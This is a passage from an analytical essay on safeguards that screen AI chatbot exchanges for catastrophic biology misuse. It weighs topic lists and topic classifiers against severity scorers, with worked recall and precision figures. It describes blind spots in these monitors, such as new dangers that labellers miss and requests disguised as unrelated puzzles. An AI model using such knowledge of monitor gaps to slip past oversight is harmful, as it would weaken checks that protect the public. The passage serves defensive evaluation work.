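This serious objection to lists applies at least as much to severity scores. If the same specialists had labelled texts about mirror bacteria before their investigation, they would probably have rated the texts harmless, and a scorer would have learned to do the same. A classifier with a broad rule, such as escalating all biology, would have done slightly better by sending these texts to the second stage, but a reviewer who shared the specialists' initial doubts would then have let them through. Once specialists recognise a new danger, a developer can add it to a list within a day, whereas a severity scorer needs new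 labels and new training.

### Whether topics are easier than severity

Broad rules catch more dangerous exchanges, but they also flag far more harmless science. If 1% of 100 million exchanges concern biology, a topic classifier with the recall and precision that OpenAI reported would escalate about 1.3 million exchanges. About 340,000 of those wouldn't be about biology, and at most ten of the rest would be catastrophic. Escalation does little harm if it triggers another automatic check, but refusing every escalated exchange would block nearly a million biology exchanges that aren't catastrophic.

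Most rules also need a classifier to decide whether their condition holds, because a text may describe a pathogen without naming it, and the stage of work is often open to interpretation. The developer may therefore have replaced one unreliable classifier with another.

A topic is much easier to label and test than severity. Most people could tell whether a text is about viruses, even if they couldn't tell whether its instructions would work. OpenAI notes that most expert red-teamers lack expertise in biological risk and may be unable to judge how harmful an output is. ChatGPT agent has two tiers of safeguards, a topic classifier and a monitor. Synthetic labels were enough to test the classifier, but the monitor's test cases needed biology experts, who compared their judgements to keep them consistent.

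A topic classifier's recall is also easier to measure, because topics are common. If 1% of traffic concerns biology, 300,000 exchanges contain the 3,000 known positives needed to support a recall of 99.9%. Collecting that many catastrophic outputs at the rate in the earlier example would take 30 billion exchanges. Missed biology exchanges are easy to find too. A topic classifier with 96% recall misses 40,000 of the million biology exchanges in 100 million, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges should contain about four of them. If the same 100 million exchanges contained ten missed catastrophic outputs, finding one would take a sample of about 26 million.

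This test measures recall for the whole topic, and recall for dangerous outputs within the topic may be much lower. Nearly all the biology in the sample will be ordinary questions that mention cells, genes or diseases by name. A classifier for questions about concert tickets could pass the same test with 99.9% recall and still never escalate the forger's puzzle, which anyone labelling the sample would have classed as arithmetic.
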